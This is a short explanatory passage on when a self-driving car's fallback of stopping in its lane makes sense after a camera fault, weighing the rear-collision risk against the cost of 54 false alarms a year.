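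**Stopping** is the last resort when no other sensor or person can take over. The car may still need its camera to find a safe place, and if it can't find one, it may have to stop in its lane. On an unlit road, drivers behind might see the stationary car too late. With 54 false alarms a year, stopping every time would add its own risk, so the maker might reserve stopping for faults that a second check confirms, such as a camera that no longer sends new frames.
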